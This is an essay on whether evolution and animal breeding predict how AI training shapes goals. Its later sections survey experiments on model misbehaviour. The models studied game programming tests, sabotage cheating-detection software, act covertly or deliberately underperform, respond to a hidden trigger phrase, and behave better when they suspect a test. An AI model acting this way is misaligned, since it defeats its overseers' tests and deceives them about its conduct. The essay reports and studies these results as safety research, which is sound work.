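Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the usual method of training AI systems on human feedback, thinks natural selection is a weak comparison because developers shape their systems deliberately, and he prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if someone bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, their descendants would quite likely have both traits across everything people now do. If the wisest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he expects it would break down only at abilities very far beyond our own.

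A breeder who wanted people to keep their genes could have selected for that directly. Long before anyone could replace DNA, she could describe the procedure to every couple and let only those who found it repellent have children. After enough generations, most people would recoil from the idea. Natural selection couldn't do this, because hunter-gatherers never faced the choice, so their reaction to it couldn't affect how many surviving children they had.

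A member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking for himself, answered that breeding fixes only the traits that somebody checks. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, which left the colour humans see free to vary. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal and know what they want, produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. AI developers have no such familiar starting point, so he expects more and stranger surprises. In the example above, the breeder's descendants might refuse DNA replacement but happily upload themselves, because she never asked about uploading.

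A critic in the same discussion, who also thinks AI is extremely dangerous, objected that this exaggerates how many strange results are likely. Modern training seems to favour simple patterns that fit the examples, and developers can supply billions of examples. AI systems learned to speak perfect English, which no one could breed a dog to do. The staff member accepted that the preference for simplicity is real and gives some hope, but he doubted that it is strong enough or that anyone knows which examples to choose.

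Countless odd goals may fit an AI system's training, but most are too complicated to be likely results. The danger is that the simplest goal that fits isn't the one the developers meant. For example, "get thanked" may well be simpler than "do people good", and it fits every training example in which the two go together.

The breeding comparison is also least informative about the situation the pessimists fear most. Another forum user noted that people went from a life with few options to one in which they could remake their surroundings, and that AI systems may go through the same change. An emperor who suspects a general of disloyalty can give him one battalion at a time, but the general's loyalty with one battalion doesn't show what he would do with the whole army. Offering an ordinary person rule of the galaxy wouldn't reveal much either, because he wouldn't believe the offer. Christiano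 also expects breeding to fail at some point, but he disagrees with the pessimists about how far off that point is.

### Why human evolution was unusual

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from the human case. In a 2023 essay, he attributed humanity's sudden rise to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. In other animals, nearly all learning dies with the individual. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time that evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

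On this account, human abilities grew so quickly because evolution had been wasting learning on an enormous scale, and culture stopped some of the waste. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they use most of their computing power on one large training run, not on millions of small learners that they delete. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards made no reference to human values, give it billions of times more computing power than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. He regards the gap between genetic fitness and what humans want as a predictable result of the same arrangement in evolution.

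Pope also argues that each person's brain learns afresh from the world around it, so selection did not train humans on the savanna and then release them into the modern world. A prehistoric hunter and a modern accountant are like two systems that began with the same program and learned from different data. The parents in the DNA replacement offer would have grown up with advertisements for it and friends who had accepted it, and their wants would partly come from that upbringing. Their acceptance would show that an old learning program can acquire new wants from new surroundings. It would be weaker evidence about how an AI system that has finished training would respond to an unfamiliar choice, but systems that keep learning while they work would be more like the parents.

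In his 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed lessons, but he thinks Pope explains only how people share ideas, not how they judge them and build on the good ones. Byrnes imagines locking some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody had given them new data. An AI system that could do this in every field would keep creating options for itself that its developers had never considered.

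Byrnes therefore replaces evolution with his demigod, Ev. She represents the programmers who write an AI system's built-in rewards, and a human lifetime of learning represents the system's training. This comparison avoids Pope's objection about wasted learning, because Ev designs the learner herself. But Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, and Byrnes acknowledges that developers who watch their systems closely would be in a very different position.

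Byrnes also gives the optimists' reason for expecting good values to extend further than abilities. People usually know whether they want something long before they know how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he already opposes making one. An AI system that learned its preferences from people would have opinions about many technologies before anyone invented them.

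The review considers several ways an AI system could stay safe. People could check each of its discoveries and give feedback, as they mostly do now. Byrnes doubts this will last, because developers will eventually build systems that make discoveries without people checking them. The system's motives might also survive its discoveries, though he thinks this is far from assured. Or developers might fix the system's central goal directly, which Ev couldn't do, though there is no historical precedent for this. He leans towards pessimism but doesn't claim that failure is certain.

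Byrnes's last option is the most relevant to abandoning genes. Developers could give AI systems social and moral drives like ours and accept whatever the systems came to want, much as most of us are content to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will choose. Cannell and the transhumanists who welcome a future without DNA already take this attitude toward their descendants. They would count the abandonment of genes as a success because the people doing it would still love, joke and quarrel. This reassurance doesn't apply to AI systems that lack those drives, and Byrnes doesn't think current training produces such drives by default.

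Byrnes's view of AI depends less on the forecast about humans than Soares's does. In the discussion under Cannell's essay, Byrnes guessed that the kind of AI he expects, if trained without special precautions, would have about a 50% chance of failing catastrophically at the goal its developers had set. He thought Soares would say 90% or more. Byrnes doesn't base his estimate on evolution, and said he mostly didn't care whether humans would keep their genes. It is enough for him that humans show a mind can fail to want what its training rewarded.

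### Describing the offer in advance

Natural selection could not act on our ancestors' responses to contraception before it existed, but AI developers can train a system on situations it has not yet faced. For example, they can ask what it would do if it could replace its users with programs that thanked it. They can write thousands of such scenarios, reward the answers they approve of, and add scenarios when somebody thinks of a new temptation. If the system later starts to misbehave, they can retrain it.

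Modern AI systems can also represent the goal their developers intend, whereas ancient humans could not represent inclusive genetic fitness. Language models are trained on moral philosophy, court judgments and many stories about real and feigned kindness. Training can therefore strengthen a system's pursuit of kindness itself, while natural selection had to rely on drives such as hunger and lust. A reader of Byrnes's review made a similar point, contrasting the crude drives that evolution gave humans with the detailed written guidance that AI companies give their models.

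This is a strong objection to the inference from genes, but a system that understands kindness also understands what will please the people scoring it, and it could learn to pursue that instead. When its trainers make mistakes, an answer that pleases them will earn a higher score than one that does people good. Harms gives the example of slaveholders training an AI system on their own approval, which would teach it to defend slavery. He also notes that one version of ChatGPT flattered users because its developers had trained it on their approval.

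Critics of *If Anyone Builds It* have raised these differences. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks evolution is a good way to show beginners that training doesn't automatically produce the intended goal, but a poor guide to how hard alignment will be. He argues that developers can watch a system in many settings, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape one mind in detail instead of choosing among random genomes, partly look inside it, and train it away from wanting power. A defender of the book replied that the analogy was never meant to be the whole argument. It shows that training and goals are related in complicated ways, and the book then adds that some of the complications will stay hidden until a system has thought for a long time, changed itself or built a successor.

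Harms answers a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and lists five differences between evolution and the reward-based training of AI systems.

| The blogger's point | Harms's answer |
|---|---|
| Developers aim for good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and evolution aimed at nothing | This gives some hope, but he doesn't see companies preparing for technologies that nobody has invented |
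| Evolution gave us drives such as lust, while developers train AI systems directly for the goal | AI systems have drives too, such as politeness, flattery and ending answers with a question |
| Evolution can't carry out a long-term plan | Neither can the training process; the people running it can, and that helps |
| Evolution rewarded fitness, not caring about fitness | Training also rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons |
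| AI systems behave better in training than animals do in the wild | Animals live in far messier conditions, and good behaviour in training isn't the question |

Harms is persuasive on the second and fourth points. The first is the one that matters for a far-off temptation, and he illustrates it with an uploaded person who edits her own mind until she wants only to work as an accountant and pile up money. She remembers eating and going for walks but has no interest in doing either again. An AI system might one day have to decide whether to help people become like her, or how much weight to give her wishes. Harms thinks almost none of a language model's training deals with such beings, just as almost nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

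The example is less troubling than he suggests, because a developer who has read it can add it to a model's training. Hanson described uploads copying themselves for wages as early as 1994. Developers can't include options that nobody has thought of, and a system that invents things faster than people can will encounter more of them. How well a model handles these options depends on whether it has learned something general from the cases in its training.

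The blogger also estimates the overall danger at 2.6%, the product of five probabilities. He gives a 90% chance that someone builds artificial superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. He then gives a 40% chance that humans don't shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can defeat them.

Harms objects that each figure should take account of the earlier failures. Many of the better methods on the blogger's list, such as training a system in varied settings, are close to the ordinary training that has already failed by that stage. If their chance of failing rose to 70%, and the chance that humans don't shut the system down also rose to 70%, the product would be about 11%. Harms adds that there may be other routes to the same disaster. That warning also applies to the abandonment argument, because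 multiplying the probabilities of its five steps gives only the chance that all five hold. AI systems could still lose their intended goals even if humans never gave up their genes.

### What trained models do outside their training

Researchers can observe how goals carry over to new situations in present AI systems, but only in situations that people can already set up. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%. In the version that *Nature* published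 in January 2026, a more capable model, GPT-4.1, gave such answers to the eight questions about half the time after the same kind of training.

In the same work, the team trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the users said they needed it for a computer security class. That copy didn't become hostile. Since the code was identical, the difference must lie in what the examples implied about whoever wrote it. Human evolution has no equivalent, since a gene for liking sugar spread regardless of what sugar might imply about the eater. These results suggest that an AI system's goals can change in large and surprising steps, but also that developers can influence those steps by explaining what an exercise is for.

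The team also produced a model that wrote flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave hostile answers to the unrelated questions when the phrase was there, and almost none when it wasn't. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would have thought it safe. An offer nobody has made yet could likewise bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment closer to the case of contraception. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop before the test could fail, then trained it on real programming tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to collect the reward without solving the problem, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to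 work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. This supports Harms's worry that good behaviour in a chat may not carry over to a system with more freedom. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Natural selection could not give our ancestors a similar explanation, such as that their taste for sugar was useful only when food was scarce.

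The remaining difficulty is that a system may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that they had trained two models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on an assessment. In more than 180 test settings unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. This is good evidence that developers can teach a rule that carries over to unfamiliar cases.

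After the training, however, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it included a statement that the model was being tested and more common if it included a statement that it was not. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test. Harms says that teaching a system to answer correctly when it knows it is being tested is little better than teaching it to say that it would never kill anyone. Couples who told researchers they would test their embryos and then conceived in the usual way also did not do what they said, but they were not trying to pass a test.

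None of these experiments gave a model the power to reshape its world and invent new ways of satisfying its wants. Byrnes made this point about the AI systems of January 2025, which he thought couldn't build much on their own discoveries. His description is out of date, because AI systems have become considerably more independent since then. But the pessimists worry most about a temptation that an AI would face when it had far more power than any test can safely give it.

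Researchers could still imitate the DNA replacement offer more closely. They could train a model to help people and score it partly on their thanks, then let it choose between real users and a program that thanks it more warmly for less effort. They could also vary how much better the substitute was, as with the clinic that offers equally healthy children. A model that always chose the real users, even when it had good reason to think nobody was watching, would have turned down a substitute, which the pessimists expect human parents not to do.
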